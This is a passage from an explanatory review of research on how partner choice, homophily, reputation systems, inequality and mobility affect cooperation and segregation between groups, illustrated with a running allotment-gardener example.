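Participants ranked the first type highest 65 per cent of the time. People of this type could pair with each other, and did so in 73 per cent of rounds, compared with 25 per cent when partners were assigned. These pairings lasted 9.7 rounds on average, while those between the most and least advantaged types lasted 1.4.

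People with low endowments and low productivity also ended up with their own type in 67 per cent of rounds, although they ranked it first only 17 per cent of the time, because nobody else wanted to pair with them. Someone who saw only the pairs might conclude that both types preferred people like themselves.

Participants of the three less advantaged types came to prefer their own type during the experiment. The researchers suggest that these participants may have wanted to avoid being rejected again. In that case, homophily resulted from segregation and did not originally cause it.

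Sorting by resources also widened the gap in earnings. The Gini index, which is 0 when everyone has the same and approaches 1 when one person has everything, was 0.25 for the starting positions. It ended at 0.24 when partners were assigned and 0.44 when participants chose them. The most advantaged quarter of participants received 34 per cent of all earnings under assignment and 52 per cent under partner choice. The least advantaged quarter's share fell from 20 per cent to 9. Total earnings did not differ detectably, so the advantaged gained largely at the expense of the rest.

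People also cooperated more with wealthier partners. In the partner-choice groups, participants contributed 71 per cent of their endowment when paired with the most advantaged type and 51 per cent when paired with the least advantaged. *Inequality and cooperation in social networks* reports an experiment in which 1,080 participants showed the same tendency. They sought out wealthier partners and cooperated more with them to keep the connection, which increased inequality across the network.

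### Do altruists find one another?

Some models assume that people sort by disposition, with altruists associating with other altruists. Simpson, Brashears and colleagues, in *Birds of Different Feathers Cooperate Together*, looked for this pattern in people's social networks and found no evidence of it. Earlier studies had shown that people can detect signs of altruism in strangers. Simpson and colleagues argue that these signs matter less between friends, because both altruists and egoists return favours when they expect to meet again. For example, a gardener whose neighbour waters her plot every summer may never find out whether he is generous or just wants her to water his in return.

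Dispositions may still affect whether a network becomes cooperative. Changing networks might produce cooperation even if everyone is selfish, because egoists cooperate to keep good partners, or they might do so only because some people are inclined to help and attract cooperative partners. To separate these possibilities, Melamed, Simpson and Harrell (2017), in *Prosocial Orientation Alters Network Dynamics and Fosters Cooperation*, measured participants' dispositions before they played. As the title indicates, prosocial dispositions did foster cooperation.

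The two studies are compatible. Prosocial people may raise cooperation in an hour-long experiment without having more altruistic friends in daily life, where they know people for years and reciprocity has time to work. But the absence of sorting among friends is a serious problem for models in which people with the same preferences or strategies seek each other out. It suggests that r may be lower for dispositions than for visible conduct or group membership.

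### What short games leave untested

Cheaters' ability to copy a tag is central to the tag models, but participants in the experiments by Aksoy and by Chen and colleagues kept the labels they were given. Cheaters could exploit members of their own group, but one in the Kandinsky group could not pose as a Klee. A closer test would be to let participants change labels between rounds of a donation game and see whether cooperators could stay ahead of the cheaters.

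These experiments also keep the same participants throughout. Participants can learn, and can imitate others when they have enough information, but they don't reproduce. The experiments can therefore show whom people choose and how they treat those partners. They cannot show whether favouritism would evolve, or whether shared ancestry would maintain it, because the participants are mostly unrelated strangers in groups that last less than two hours.

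The stakes are also low. Participants in the experiment on unequal resources earned an average of €0.96 from their decisions, on top of a fixed €8.15. This may matter little for favouritism, since a meta-analysis cited in that study found people favoured their own group about as much in hypothetical decisions as in paid ones. The meta-analysis is weaker evidence of how people respond to large temptations, because most paid decisions in such experiments involve small sums.

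Finally, changing partners is unusually easy in these experiments. Participants in Chen and colleagues' experiment could end a tie without penalty and invite several new neighbours in the same round. To leave a bad neighbour, gardeners may have to give up their plot, wait for another one and start again on unfamiliar soil. They would probably tolerate more cheating before they left, and a preference for similar neighbours might take much longer to segregate the allotment.

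## What is lost when groups cooperate internally but stay apart?

If a preference for similar neighbours did segregate the allotment, the gardeners might be glad, because people who already refuse to help the other hat colour would no longer have meetings in which nobody helps. The loss appears only when the allotment is compared with a site where everyone mixes and helps everyone, and its size depends on what the two groups could have done for each other.

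### Who gains from separation

Suppose that 80 per cent of the gardeners wear green, 20 per cent wear blue, and all of them are discriminators. If they meet at random, a green gardener earns b − c in the 80 per cent of meetings that are with other greens and nothing in the rest, so she averages 0.8(b − c). A blue gardener averages only 0.2(b − c). With b = 3 and c = 1, the payoffs per meeting are:

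| | Green majority | Blue minority | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Meet at random, help own colour** | 1.6 | 0.4 | 1.36 |
| **Meet and help only own colour** | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| **Meet at random, help everyone** | 2 | 2 | 2 |

Once people discriminate, separation raises the minority's payoff fivefold and the majority's by only a quarter. Blue gardeners, as the minority, therefore have the most to gain from a field of their own, even if they have nothing against green gardeners.

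They would gain just as much if everyone helped everyone, but again nobody gains by starting alone. A blue gardener who did so would lose more than a green one, because 80 per cent of her meetings are with the other colour. Her average would fall from 0.4 to −0.4, while a green gardener's would fall from 1.6 to 1.4.

Separation also removes the immediate reason to change, because gardeners who never meet those of the other colour lose nothing by being unwilling to help them. If the site later merged its two fields, the average payoff would drop at once from 2 to 1.36.

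### What an overall cooperation rate can hide

Let s be the share of meetings that take place within groups, and let p_in and p_out be the rates of help within and between groups. The overall cooperation rate is then

C = s × p_in + (1 − s) × p_out

Very different populations can have the same C. In each of these, people help 90 per cent of the time:

| | Meetings within groups | Help within groups | Help between groups |
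|---|---|---|---|
| **Mixed, no favouritism** | 68% | 90% | 90% |
| **Mixed, some favouritism** | 68% | 100% | 69% |
| **Mostly separate, discriminators only** | 90% | 100% | 0% |

Random mixing produces the 68 per cent when the groups make up 80 and 20 per cent of the population, since 0.8² + 0.2² = 0.68.

The overall rate of cooperation can rise even when people become less helpful to both their own group and the other one. Suppose that help within groups falls from 90 to 85 per cent and help between groups from 40 to 20 per cent, while the share of meetings within groups rises from 68 to 95 per cent. Overall cooperation then rises from 74 to 82 per cent, because more meetings are now within groups, where people help more often.

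An average over both groups also hides differences between them. Among discriminators who meet at random, the overall cooperation rate is 68 per cent, but greens receive help in 80 per cent of their meetings and blues in 20 per cent. If the groups never meet, p_out is undefined. People in a fully separated population could cooperate completely whatever their attitude to outsiders, and a researcher would have to bring the groups together to find out what that attitude is.

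### When outsiders have more to offer

So far, meeting an outsider has been worth no more than meeting one's own kind. Now suppose that the greens know about fruit trees and the blues about bees, so that help from the other colour saves B = 5 hours instead of 3. Helping still costs one hour. If everyone mixes and helps, a green gardener gains an average of 0.8 × 2 + 0.2 × 4 = 2.4 hours and a blue one 0.2 × 2 + 0.8 × 4 = 3.6. Separation would reduce both averages to 2, so the blue minority would lose more than the green majority, even though the minority gains most from separation among discriminators.

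Between these extremes, people help outsiders some of the time. If both sides help at the rate p_out, a mixed meeting is worth p_out(B − c) on average, compared with p_in(b − c) for a meeting within a group. Separation therefore costs more than it protects when

p_out > p_in × (b − c)/(B − c)

With these numbers and full cooperation within groups, p_out must exceed one half. If people help their own group only 80 per cent of the time, a p_out of 40 per cent is enough. Group sizes affect the number of meetings at stake but not the threshold.

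Among strict discriminators p_out is zero, so mixing is not worthwhile however large B is. A large B also gives no one a reason to start helping outsiders, because the recipient gets the extra benefit and the helper still saves c by refusing.

Some joint work requires different skills. A whaling crew needs a harpooner and a helmsman, and each does better with the other than with someone who has the same skill. Beheim and Bell (2024), in *Why cultural distance can promote*, compared such cases with cooperative dilemmas. They measured the distance between groups as the share of all variation in behaviour that lies between groups, which equals the assortment index for gardeners who meet only their own hat colour. In dilemmas, more distance always favours the behaviour that is better for the group. When skills complement each other, more distance can slow that behaviour's spread, because people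 more often meet others with the same skill. Whether it does so depends on how common each skill is.

This loss arises only if skills follow group lines. If both colours included fruit growers and beekeepers, each could manage without the other.

### Choosing friends by traits that do not matter

A gardener who chooses by hat may also miss good partners when hats have nothing to do with skill. The best pruner on the site has an 80 per cent chance of wearing green, so greens who ask only greens have a 20 per cent chance of missing her, and blues who ask only blues have an 80 per cent chance.

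Choosing similar friends may have a compensating benefit, because it can make networks more clustered. *Herding Friends in Similarity-Based Architecture of Social Networks* (David-Barrett, 2020) models 500 people who each start with siblings and cousins and add friends until they have about 60 contacts. Each person has a trait represented by a number between 0 and 100. When people chose friends with similar numbers, their networks were more clustered than when they chose at random. If A picks the two people most like her, those two are also like each other and will probably become friends.

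People can choose friends by any trait, as long as they agree on which one to use. But David-Barrett relies on earlier work for the claim that people cooperate more in tightly knit networks. The model offers a reason to choose friends by an irrelevant trait, but it includes no tasks at which a friend might be good or bad, so it doesn't estimate how much skill people give up by choosing this way.

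Neal and Neal (2013), in *The (In)compatibility of Diversity and Sense of Community*, examined the loss of contact between groups in such networks. They simulated 500 neighbourhoods with two types of resident, from almost fully segregated to evenly mixed. Residents were more likely to befriend people who were similar and people who lived nearby. By their formula, two similar neighbours have a 50 per cent chance of becoming friends, compared with about 8 per cent for two different neighbours or two similar people who live far apart.

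In simulated neighbourhoods, friendships were less clustered where the population was more mixed, with a correlation of −0.85. In a segregated neighbourhood, the people nearby are also similar, so residents choose their friends from the same small circle. The relationship was negative for every combination of preferences for similar and nearby friends tested. The differences were moderate, though, with the examples of closely and loosely knit neighbourhoods scoring 0.33 and 0.22 on a scale from 0 to 1. Clustering is also only a stand-in for cohesion, because the simulation doesn't include residents helping each other.

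The trade-off depends partly on treating differences as permanent. In *Diversity and Community Can Co-exist*, Stivala, Robins and colleagues (2016) found that the trade-off remained when people had several fixed traits instead of one, but could weaken or disappear when most traits were ones people pick up from those around them, such as musical taste. In some of these runs, friendships were most tightly knit when neighbourhoods had a little diversity rather than none. A taste for diversity may reduce segregation less than one would expect. In *An Experimental Study of Segregation Mechanisms*, Tsvetkova, Nilsson and colleagues (2015) found that adding this taste to a preference for similar neighbours barely reduced segregation.

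### Why hard times make outsiders too risky

People may also give up valuable contacts with outsiders because they cannot risk a failure. In the main example in *Polarization under rising inequality and economic decline* (Stewart, McCarty and Bryson, 2018), a meeting within the group always yields 0.5, while a meeting with an outsider yields 1.0 with probability 0.6 and otherwise nothing. Meeting outsiders therefore yields more on average, 0.6 against 0.5, and people who are comfortably off should prefer it.

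But a person's welfare in the model drops steeply when her income falls below a certain level, such as the poverty line. Suppose that she has five meetings and must earn a minimum from them. Her chances of reaching it are:

| Minimum she needs | All five with her own group | All five with outsiders |
|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 100% | 99% |
| 2.2 | 100% | 68% |
| 3.5 | 0% | 34% |

In good times, a person needs little from her interactions, so she can risk dealing with outsiders, who offer a higher average benefit. As the economy declines, she needs more, and interacting with her own group becomes the better choice because it is safer. When things are so bad that her own group is sure not to provide enough, it makes sense to gamble on outsiders again.

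In a second version, an outsider must agree to the meeting. If people choose their own group with probability p, an attempt to deal with an outsider succeeds with probability 0.6(1 − p). Even for someone who cares only about average earnings, outsiders are then worthwhile only if 0.6(1 − p) > 0.5, that is, if p is below one sixth. So in the simulations, the groups separated when the economy declined and stayed apart when it recovered. Nobody gained by switching back alone, although everybody would have earned 20 per cent more if all had switched together.

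Inequality had the same effect in an economy that was healthy on average. When a tenth of the population was very well off and the rest were close to the threshold, the poorer majority withdrew from outsiders, and the rich imitated them. Partner choice can in turn increase inequality, as it did in the experiment where participants with unequal resources chose their partners.

Stewart and colleagues report that in the elections from 2008 to 2016, supporters of the two main parties were more hostile to each other in US states with more income inequality. This is a correlation, and it concerns how warmly people feel towards a party, which may not reflect whom they are willing to deal with.

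*Inequality, Identity, and Partisanship* (Stewart, Plotkin and McCarty, 2021) added taxes that pay for public goods. Enough redistribution kept the groups from separating, because a failed meeting no longer ruined anyone. A little redistribution could be worse than none in a stable, prosperous economy, because public goods depend on successful meetings. When some people withdraw from outsiders, everyone's income falls and more people have reason to withdraw. Redistribution worked only if it came before the groups separated. After that, reuniting them required either a shock or a good economy in which enough people changed their behaviour at the same time.

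### When tolerant groups turn intolerant

Hardship can also stop people from helping outsiders whom they continue to meet. Martinez-Vaquero and Cuesta (2014), in *Spreading of intolerance under economic stress*, modelled this in a large population with two groups and random meetings. One person in each meeting can help the other, and everyone else watches and privately judges her good or bad. Tolerant people apply the same rules to both groups. Broadly, they help those in good standing and think badly of anyone who refuses to. Intolerant people make four exceptions:

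- They never help members of the other group.
- They judge members of the other group bad, whatever those members do.
- They judge members of their own group good for refusing to help an outsider.
- They judge members of their own group bad for helping an outsider.

An ordinary discriminator follows only the first of these rules. The last two rules also damage the reputation of insiders who are willing to help both groups.

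Economic stress is the probability ε that a person who wants to help lacks the means. Onlookers see only a refusal and judge her accordingly. A helper gives up c and earns a good reputation, which brings her b the next time only if the next helper has the means. Helping is therefore worthwhile if (1 − ε)b > c. Once ε exceeds (b − c)/b, cheaters can invade under six of the eight moral codes in the study. With b = 3 and c = 1, that threshold is two failures in every three attempts to help.

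Intolerance spreads under similar conditions. It does better than outright cheating because intolerant people still cooperate with their own group. Minorities turn intolerant first, probably in part because their members meet more outsiders and so save more by refusing to help them. In the 80/20 example, a blue gardener who turns against greens stops helping in up to 80 per cent of her meetings, while a green who turns against blues stops helping in at most 20 per cent.

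Under the other two codes, someone in bad standing can recover only by helping a person in good standing. Intolerance never invaded a tolerant population that followed either code. Martinez-Vaquero and Cuesta attribute this to slower forgiveness under these codes.

Under the six more forgiving codes, intolerance is hard to reverse. Tolerance can return once the economy improves if only a minority has become intolerant, but no improvement is enough if both groups have. Subsidising one group changed only that group, even when the subsidy made helping outsiders free. Subsidising both could restore tolerance everywhere, but intolerance spread again when the subsidies stopped, unless the economy had improved in the meantime.

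In *Inequality leads to the evolution of intolerance in reputation-based populations*, Martinez-Vaquero (2023) let the two groups face different levels of stress. With two groups, the Gini index is the richer group's share of income minus its share of the population. If attempts to help fail half the time for the blue minority and a quarter of the time for the green majority, the greens, who are 80 per cent of the population, have 86 per cent of the income, so the index is about 0.06.

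Tolerant populations that resisted intolerance when the groups were equal could become vulnerable to it when inequality rose, even though total wealth stayed the same. Moving resources to a vulnerable group protected it, but moving too much made the other group vulnerable instead. Redistribution therefore had to reduce inequality, and it worked best before intolerance appeared. In some cases it could still restore tolerance after a minority had turned intolerant, but only by first making that minority richer than the majority and equalising wealth later. Once both groups were intolerant, no distribution of wealth brought tolerance back. These are best-case results because the model assumes that no resources are lost in redistribution.

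Inequality could also lead tolerant people to favour the other group over their own. In one example, a poor minority, making up 30 per cent of the population, remained tolerant while the rich majority refused to help it. Under some codes, minority members were about three times as willing to help the majority as to help each other. Poverty kept them from helping, which gave them bad reputations, and they penalised one another for this as usual. The example is extreme because the formulas imply that the majority has all the income and the minority's attempts to help always fail, so it describes only intentions.

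Both reputation models show whether a few newcomers with a different attitude can begin to spread, but not where the population ends up. Still, redistribution works better as prevention than as a cure in these models, as it does in the models of risky meetings, but for different reasons. In the models of risky meetings, people avoid outsiders because a failed meeting could ruin them. In the reputation models, they do so because a good reputation no longer benefits them.

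### Prejudice and conflict

Critics of segregation usually worry more about prejudice and violence than about missed opportunities to exchange help. None of these models shows separation producing either prejudice or violence. Stewart and colleagues use "polarization" to mean how often people choose their own group. They suggest that conflicts escalate more easily when groups gain nothing from each other, but their simulations don't include fighting. In the reputation models, intolerant people think badly of all outsiders, but the strategy is defined that way, regardless of how often the groups meet.

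Neal and Neal treat contact as necessary for respect between groups, but they measure only contact. They note that superficial contact can also create tension. David-Barrett mentions a split in the network as a possible downside of choosing similar friends but does not calculate its effects.

Better evidence on prejudice comes from outside game theory. Stivala and colleagues cite a large meta-analysis that found that contact between groups typically reduces prejudice, so keeping groups apart probably helps preserve it. A model of this loss would need people whose opinion of the other group changes with experience. Modeling conflict would require a way for people to harm each other, because the worst anyone can do in a donation game is refuse to help, which leaves the other person no worse off than if they had never met.

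## Can cooperation last in a mixed population?

Groups that stay apart lose the benefits of cooperating with each other, and they may stay apart even after discrimination ends, as they did under Traulsen and Claussen's forecast rule. For cooperation to last in a mixed population, there must be contact between groups and some protection against cheaters. Researchers have tried to achieve both through better information about how people behave, gains from dealing with someone different, and movement that breaks up clusters of similar neighbours.

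### Reputations that cover the other group

In indirect reciprocity, people decide whether to help someone based on how that person has treated others. A gardener who has never dealt with a neighbour can water his garden because he has watered somebody else's. This earns her a good reputation, which later brings her help from people she has never helped. But an outsider may not be able to tell from her reputation how she treats people outside her group, which is what he most needs to know.

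Simpson, Montgomery and Melamed (2023), in *Reputations for treatment of outgroup members*, tested what happens when people's reputations include how they treat outgroup members. They recruited 1,073 people in the United States, classed each as a Democrat or a Republican, and placed them in 40 networks of about 27. Participants started with four or five randomly chosen neighbours on average. In each of 18 rounds, they decided how many of 50 units to send to each neighbour, who received double the amount. Every four rounds they could cut one tie and, if they did, propose a new one. The other person had to agree to a new tie but could not prevent a cut.

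When participants chose whom to approach, they saw a reputation score for each candidate, based on what that person had sent to neighbours over the previous three rounds. There were four conditions, with ten networks in each:

- **control**: party hidden, one score for the average sent to all neighbours
- **undifferentiated**: party visible, the same single score
- **parochial**: party visible, one score for the average sent to members of the candidate's own party
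- **separate**: party visible, one score for treatment of the candidate's own party and another for treatment of the other party

The table shows how much extra participants sent to their own party in the first eight rounds, and the odds that they would propose a tie to someone from their own party over a similar candidate from the other. The last column is an index of segregation at the end, which is 0 when ties between the parties are as common as expected by chance and 1 when there are none.

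| Condition | Extra units sent to own party | Odds of approaching own party | Final segregation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Control | −0.7 | – | −0.07 |
| Undifferentiated | 2.6 | 3.4 to 1 | 0.32 |
| Parochial | 5.2 | 4.2 to 1 | 0.36 |
| Separate | 1.4 | 2.6 to 1 | 0.08 |

Making party visible segregated the networks when reputations were undifferentiated or parochial, but with separate scores, segregation did not differ significantly from the control condition. Cooperation was high in all four conditions by the end, so the overall cooperation rate would not have shown this difference in segregation.

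In every condition, participants tended to cut ties with neighbours who sent them little. Under parochial reputations they also favoured their own party, and a neighbour from the other party had to send 14.4 units more than one from their own to be equally likely to keep the tie. Participants with separate scores cut the fewest ties. Whether people accepted a proposal depended mainly on the proposer's generosity, and party made no significant difference.

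A single score can hide favouritism. Suppose a Democrat has equal numbers of neighbours from each party and sends 50 units to each Democrat and 10 to each Republican. Her average score is 30, the same as a Democrat who sends 30 to everyone. A Republican who cannot tell them apart may decide it is safer to approach another Republican. With a separate score for each party, he could see that the first Democrat sends Republicans 10 and the second sends them 30, so he would know to be wary of only the first. Separate scores also give both Democrats a reason to treat Republicans well.

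Simpson and colleagues found that participants preferred members of their own party who had treated the other party well. Separate scores could instead have made things worse, because a public record would make insiders who help outsiders easy to find, and intolerant people in the reputation models of Martinez-Vaquero and Cuesta think badly of such insiders.

The experiment is better evidence that separate scores reduce segregation than that they eliminate it. With ten networks per condition, the true difference from the control could plausibly be between slightly below zero and about 0.3. Participants with separate scores also favoured their own party significantly more than control participants did, although this difference was no longer significant once the analysis accounted for how much each neighbour had just sent them. These participants also cut few ties, so their networks, which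 started out random, had less opportunity to segregate. Their preference for approaching their own party might have had more effect in a longer game.

The setting also favoured cooperation. The scores recorded what people had sent, whereas partisans outside the laboratory may judge the same act differently depending on who did it. Participants were also earning money together rather than competing over politics, where one party's gain often looks like the other's loss.

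### One reputation for a whole group

Personal reputations are hard to keep track of. On an allotment with 50 gardeners in green hats and 50 in blue, a green gardener would have to remember 99 reputations to judge everybody individually, or 198 if she kept two scores for each person. If she gave all the blues a single shared reputation, she would have to remember only 50.

Masuda (2012), in *Ingroup favoritism and intergroup cooperation under indirect reciprocity based on group reputation*, analysed a population in which people know the personal reputations of members of their own group but judge outsiders by their group's reputation. They play a donation game, and a share r_in of their meetings is with members of their own group.

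In a very large group, one cheater does not affect the group's name. Outsiders therefore go on helping her, and only her own group can punish her. If everyone else cooperates, she saves c in every meeting and loses b in the share r_in of meetings that are with her own group. Cooperating is better for her if

b × r_in > c

With b = 3 and c = 1, more than a third of her meetings must be within her group. This is the assortment condition with r_in in place of r.

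The condition is the same whether people help everyone or only their own group. Which of these they do depends on how observers judge someone who refuses to help an outsider. These are the main stable outcomes when half of all meetings are within groups:

| How observers judge a refusal to help an outsider | Help given to outsiders | Average payoff |
|---|---|---|
| Both her group and other groups condemn it, unless the outsider's group has a bad name | Always | 2 |
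| Her own group uses this rule, but other groups condemn every refusal | Half of the time | 1.5 |
| Her own group approves of it | Never | 1 |

The first outcome depends on a group policing its own members. A green gardener who refuses to water for a blue does no direct harm to other greens, but they still think worse of her. Masuda explains that if they didn't, her refusal would damage the reputation of greens in general.

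In the second outcome, mistakes spread. If observers wrongly give the blues a bad reputation, the greens refuse to help them, and other groups then think badly of the greens for refusing. Eventually a group is as likely to have a bad reputation as a good one, whatever its members do.

The third outcome needs a double standard, because greens must condemn refusing a green but approve of refusing a blue. When Masuda required people to use the same rule for every kind of meeting, only full cooperation within and between groups survived. This suggests that a consistent standard could partly substitute for better information. But the analysis only tests whether an outcome is stable once it exists, and universal cheating is stable under every rule. It doesn't explain how a population would abandon a double standard.

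Group reputations also limit how much a population can mix. If four equal-sized groups mixed at random, only a quarter of meetings would be within groups. Assuming the condition applies to a few large groups, cooperation would require a benefit more than four times the cost. Personal reputations that outsiders can see, like those in the 2023 experiment, do not impose this limit, because outsiders can refuse to help an individual cheater.

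Cooperation also depends on how often players can see one another's strategies. In *Tag-based indirect reciprocity by incomplete social information* (Masuda and Ohtsuki, 2007), cheating is best if they never can, and cooperating is best if they always can. In between, the players most likely to succeed are discriminators, who help only those with similar tags. A little more information can therefore lead to favouritism instead of general cooperation. *Groupwise information sharing promotes ingroup favoritism in indirect reciprocity* (2012) connects favouritism with reputations that circulate within groups, so it also matters who shares the information.

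*Stereotyping by strategy standing diversifies cooperation patterns in indirect reciprocity* (2026) points out that most models of stereotyping start from ready-made groups, such as those defined by hat colour. It instead applies a shared impression to everyone who uses the same strategy. A cheater in a blue hat would then damage the reputation of other cheaters rather than of others in blue hats, but observers would have to be able to recognise a strategy.

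People seem able to make the kind of judgement that full cooperation requires in Masuda's model. In *Social norms and group-bounded indirect reciprocity*, Tateishi and Imada (2026) divided 604 people in Japan into groups by their preference for Klee or Kandinsky. Each participant rated 16 imaginary donors who had or had not given money to someone with a good or a bad record. Participants judged refusing a good recipient more harshly than refusing a bad one in either group. Tateishi and Imada had expected them to consider the recipient's record mainly when donor and recipient both belonged to their own group, but this difference appeared only for donors who had given money.

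These ratings had no consequences for the participants, so they may not predict whom people would help. In more direct experiments, people cooperate more with both insiders and outsiders when their own reputation is at stake, according to *Networks of reliable reputations and cooperation*.

### When difference pays

Reputation gives people a reason to help outsiders, even those with nothing special to offer. If outsiders do have something special to offer, individuals might come to prefer partners unlike themselves.

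Fu, Nowak and colleagues (2012) modelled the choice between similar and different partners in *The Evolution of Homophily*. When two individuals with the same tag interact, each earns S, perhaps because they communicate easily. When their tags differ, each earns D, as when a farmer trades with a baker. Individuals meet at random, and each inherits a probability of wanting a partner with its own tag at any given meeting. Otherwise it wants one with a different tag. Two individuals interact only if each is the kind of partner the other wants, and otherwise they earn nothing.

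Homophily evolves if S > K × D, and heterophily evolves if S is lower than that. K depends on the number of tags and on how often offspring get a new tag or preference. The next table uses the formula for K to give the value that the payoff ratio D/S must exceed for heterophily to evolve if one offspring per generation gets a random preference.

| Offspring with a random tag, per generation | Two tags | Ten tags |
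|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 28 | 15 |
| 1 | 4.0 | 1.8 |
| 10 | 1.4 | 0.32 |
| 100 | 1.04 | 0.13 |

When new tags rarely appear, one tag usually becomes common by chance. Individuals that prefer partners with a different tag then find few of them, however beneficial those partners would be. Such partners are easy to find when new tags appear often. With ten tags that change often, this preference, called heterophily, can evolve even when a different partner is worth less than a similar one, because nearly everyone has a different tag.

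Each preference also changes how common each tag is. In a heterophilic population, individuals with rare tags have the most potential partners, so they do well and the tags become equally common. In a homophilic population, individuals with the most common tag have the advantage, and their tag tends to replace the others.

Fu and colleagues concluded that homophily evolves easily, which would explain why it is so widespread. They estimated preferences from 11 datasets on people, dolphins, monkeys and zebras, and found a bias towards similar partners in all of them. But the effect in their model is small. Ramazi, Cao and Weissing (2016) note in *Evolutionary Dynamics of Homophily and Heterophily* that the average probability of wanting a similar partner was often only 0.51 or 0.52, where 0.5 means no preference.

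Ramazi and colleagues simulated 1,000 individuals with ten possible tags and made payoffs matter more for reproduction. When each individual accepted either only its own tag or only other tags, heterophily won nearly every run in which S was up to 6.5 times D. If ten tags are equally common, nine out of ten strangers have a different tag, so an individual that accepts only its own tag misses most of its opportunities.

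They then added individuals that would interact with anyone. This strategy usually did best, since refusing a partner always meant earning nothing. What happened to the tags depended on the payoffs:

- If D was larger than S, all the tags survived. Homophily disappeared, and heterophilic individuals coexisted with a larger number that accepted everyone.
- If S was larger than D, one tag eventually took over. Homophilic individuals survived, but only because they no longer had anyone to refuse.

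In the first case, heterophilic individuals survive because they tend to have rare tags. Among individuals with the same tag, those that accept everyone do better, because they also earn S from partners like themselves. But individuals with rare tags seldom meet others with the same tag, so they lose little by refusing them, and they earn the higher payoff D in nearly all their meetings.

A population can therefore stay mixed even if most of its members don't prefer difference, as long as different partners are worth more and nobody loses by interacting. In a donation game, however, the helper loses c and can avoid that loss by refusing. These two models have no cheaters, so they explain when a population mixes but not how it protects cooperation. *Random tags can sustain high heterophily levels* (Flaig and Houy, 2021) cites a proof that individuals who help only those with different tags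 cannot persist alongside cheaters in a well-mixed population.

Flaig and Houy studied a grid on which each agent played a donation game with its eight neighbours. Each agent had one of two tags, and helping gave the recipient 4.2 times what the helper gave up. About 10 per cent of agents helped only those with the other tag when offspring inherited their parents' tags, compared with about 40 per cent when every newborn got a random tag.

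If tags are inherited, agents that help only those with the other tag don't help their own offspring, and their offspring don't help them. If tags are random, half of an agent's offspring have the other tag, so relatives can help each other. Random tags also maintain the supply of agents with the other tag that this strategy needs.

Flaig and Houy found that agents that helped only the other tag left 1.12 offspring on average, while agents that helped only their own tag left 0.88, even though both kinds had the same average payoff at the start. The argument above doesn't explain this difference, because it applies equally to agents that help only their own tag, half of whose offspring share their tag. The difference comes from the neighbours' payoffs, because neighbours compete to fill the same sites. Suppose a red agent has eight blue neighbours, and all nine help only the other tag. The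 red agent gets help from all eight, but the blues don't help one another. If all nine were red and helped only their own tag, the agent in the middle would get just as much help, but its neighbours would also help each other and so be stronger competitors.

The result disappears when agents have four neighbours, and it requires particular values of the benefit, the mutation rate and the strength of selection. The random-tag population is also not very cooperative. About half of its agents are cheaters, and the 40 per cent who help only agents with the other tag refuse about half of their neighbours. Even if all the remaining agents helped everyone, agents would help in only about 30 per cent of decisions.

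In this outcome, as in the mixed outcome of Ichinose and colleagues, there is contact and help between groups but little help within them. Universal cooperators, however, took over Flaig and Houy's grid when tags were random and the benefit was larger. That would be cooperation in a fully mixed population, but it depends on a marker unrelated to ancestry. Language and religion don't meet this condition because most people learn them from their parents.

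### Movement and memory

On a grid, tags indicate ancestry partly because relatives stay close together. Movement separates relatives and brings different groups into contact. *The Inevitability of Ethnocentrism Revisited* (De, Gelfand and colleagues, 2015) added movement to Hammond and Axelrod's model. In every period, each agent moves to a random empty site with probability m.

The agents also have a memory. Some judge by group, so their behaviour towards a neighbour can depend on how the last agent they met from that neighbour's group treated them. Others judge by individual and consider only how that neighbour treated them last time. Both kinds can also ignore the past and always cooperate or always cheat, and those that judge by group can treat their own group differently from others. Offspring inherit their parents' way of judging.

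With no movement, 75 per cent of agents judged others by their group after 30,000 periods, and most of these helped their own group and refused others. When the chance of moving in each period (m) was above 0.02, about 80 per cent judged others as individuals, and about 70 per cent of those played tit-for-tat. This change needed only about one move for every five lifetimes, since agents live for ten periods on average.

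De and colleagues attribute the change to clusters breaking up. An agent that helps only its own group does well when surrounded by that group, but movement gives it more neighbours from other groups. Movement also makes members of a group behave less alike, so group membership predicts an individual's behaviour less well.

Movement helps only up to a point. When m was above 0.1, cooperation broke down and most agents cheated. This may be partly because neighbours have less time to reciprocate. Two neighbours interact for an average of 5.3 periods if nobody moves and 2.9 if m is 0.1. But this is probably not the whole explanation. Tit-for-tat can resist cheaters if the chance of another round exceeds c/b, which is one third here. At m = 0.1, that chance is still 66 per cent. Movement also takes agents away from their relatives, and in Kaznatcheev and Shultz's simulations cooperation never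 developed when offspring were placed at random.

De and colleagues also compared the 50 US states. In states where more residents had been born elsewhere, people were more interested in other cultures (a correlation of 0.61) and less likely to agree that Americans should always buy American products (a correlation of −0.65). These correlations are strong, but they don't show that moving makes people more open. Open-minded people may move more often, and mobile states may differ in wealth or education. The questions were also about foreign cultures and goods, not about whether people help neighbours from another group. In the University of Maryland's *Moving Matters* (2015), Michele Gelfand, one of the researchers, cautions that the model is very abstract and will not apply to every situation.

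The agents in this model move at random. People usually choose where to go, and their choices can separate a population, as in Schelling's model. De and colleagues acknowledge that mobility might not reduce favouritism if people move mainly to join their own group.

Mobility can help similar people group together even if nobody moves house. In-Mind's *To affinity and beyond!* discusses why people in Japan do not seem to choose similar friends, although people everywhere supposedly prefer similarity. It describes Schug and colleagues' proposal that the reason is relational mobility, the opportunity a society gives people to form new relationships. People with few such opportunities keep the friends they have, whatever their preferences. In an experiment by Chen and colleagues, networks also became more segregated when participants could change their ties more often.

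Mobility makes group membership less informative, but it also lets people act more easily on a preference for their own group. Which effect is stronger probably depends on why people move and whether they can learn about individuals when they arrive.

### Starting apart and mixing later

Another possibility is that cooperation needs separation only at the beginning. This can work when the benefit of cooperating depends on how many others cooperate, but not in a simple donation game, where cheaters would take over once the sorting stopped.

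Suppose gardeners meet in random groups of five to dig a drain. Each digger spends an hour, and the drain saves every member three hours, but it works only if at least four of them dig. A gardener's digging makes the difference only when exactly three of the other four dig. If a share x of all gardeners dig, the probability of this is 4x³(1 − x). Digging is worthwhile when three times this probability exceeds one, which happens when x is between about 59 and 88 per cent.

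If only a few gardeners dig, cheaters take over. But if sorting first raises the share of diggers above 59 per cent, that share will settle at about 88 per cent after sorting ends. *Ancestral social environments plus nonlinear benefits can explain cooperation in human societies* analyses games of this kind, in which people first cooperate in groups of relatives. Cooperation could then persist as groups became less closely related, in some cases even when relatives no longer grouped together at all. The paper offers this as an explanation of how people came to cooperate with strangers.

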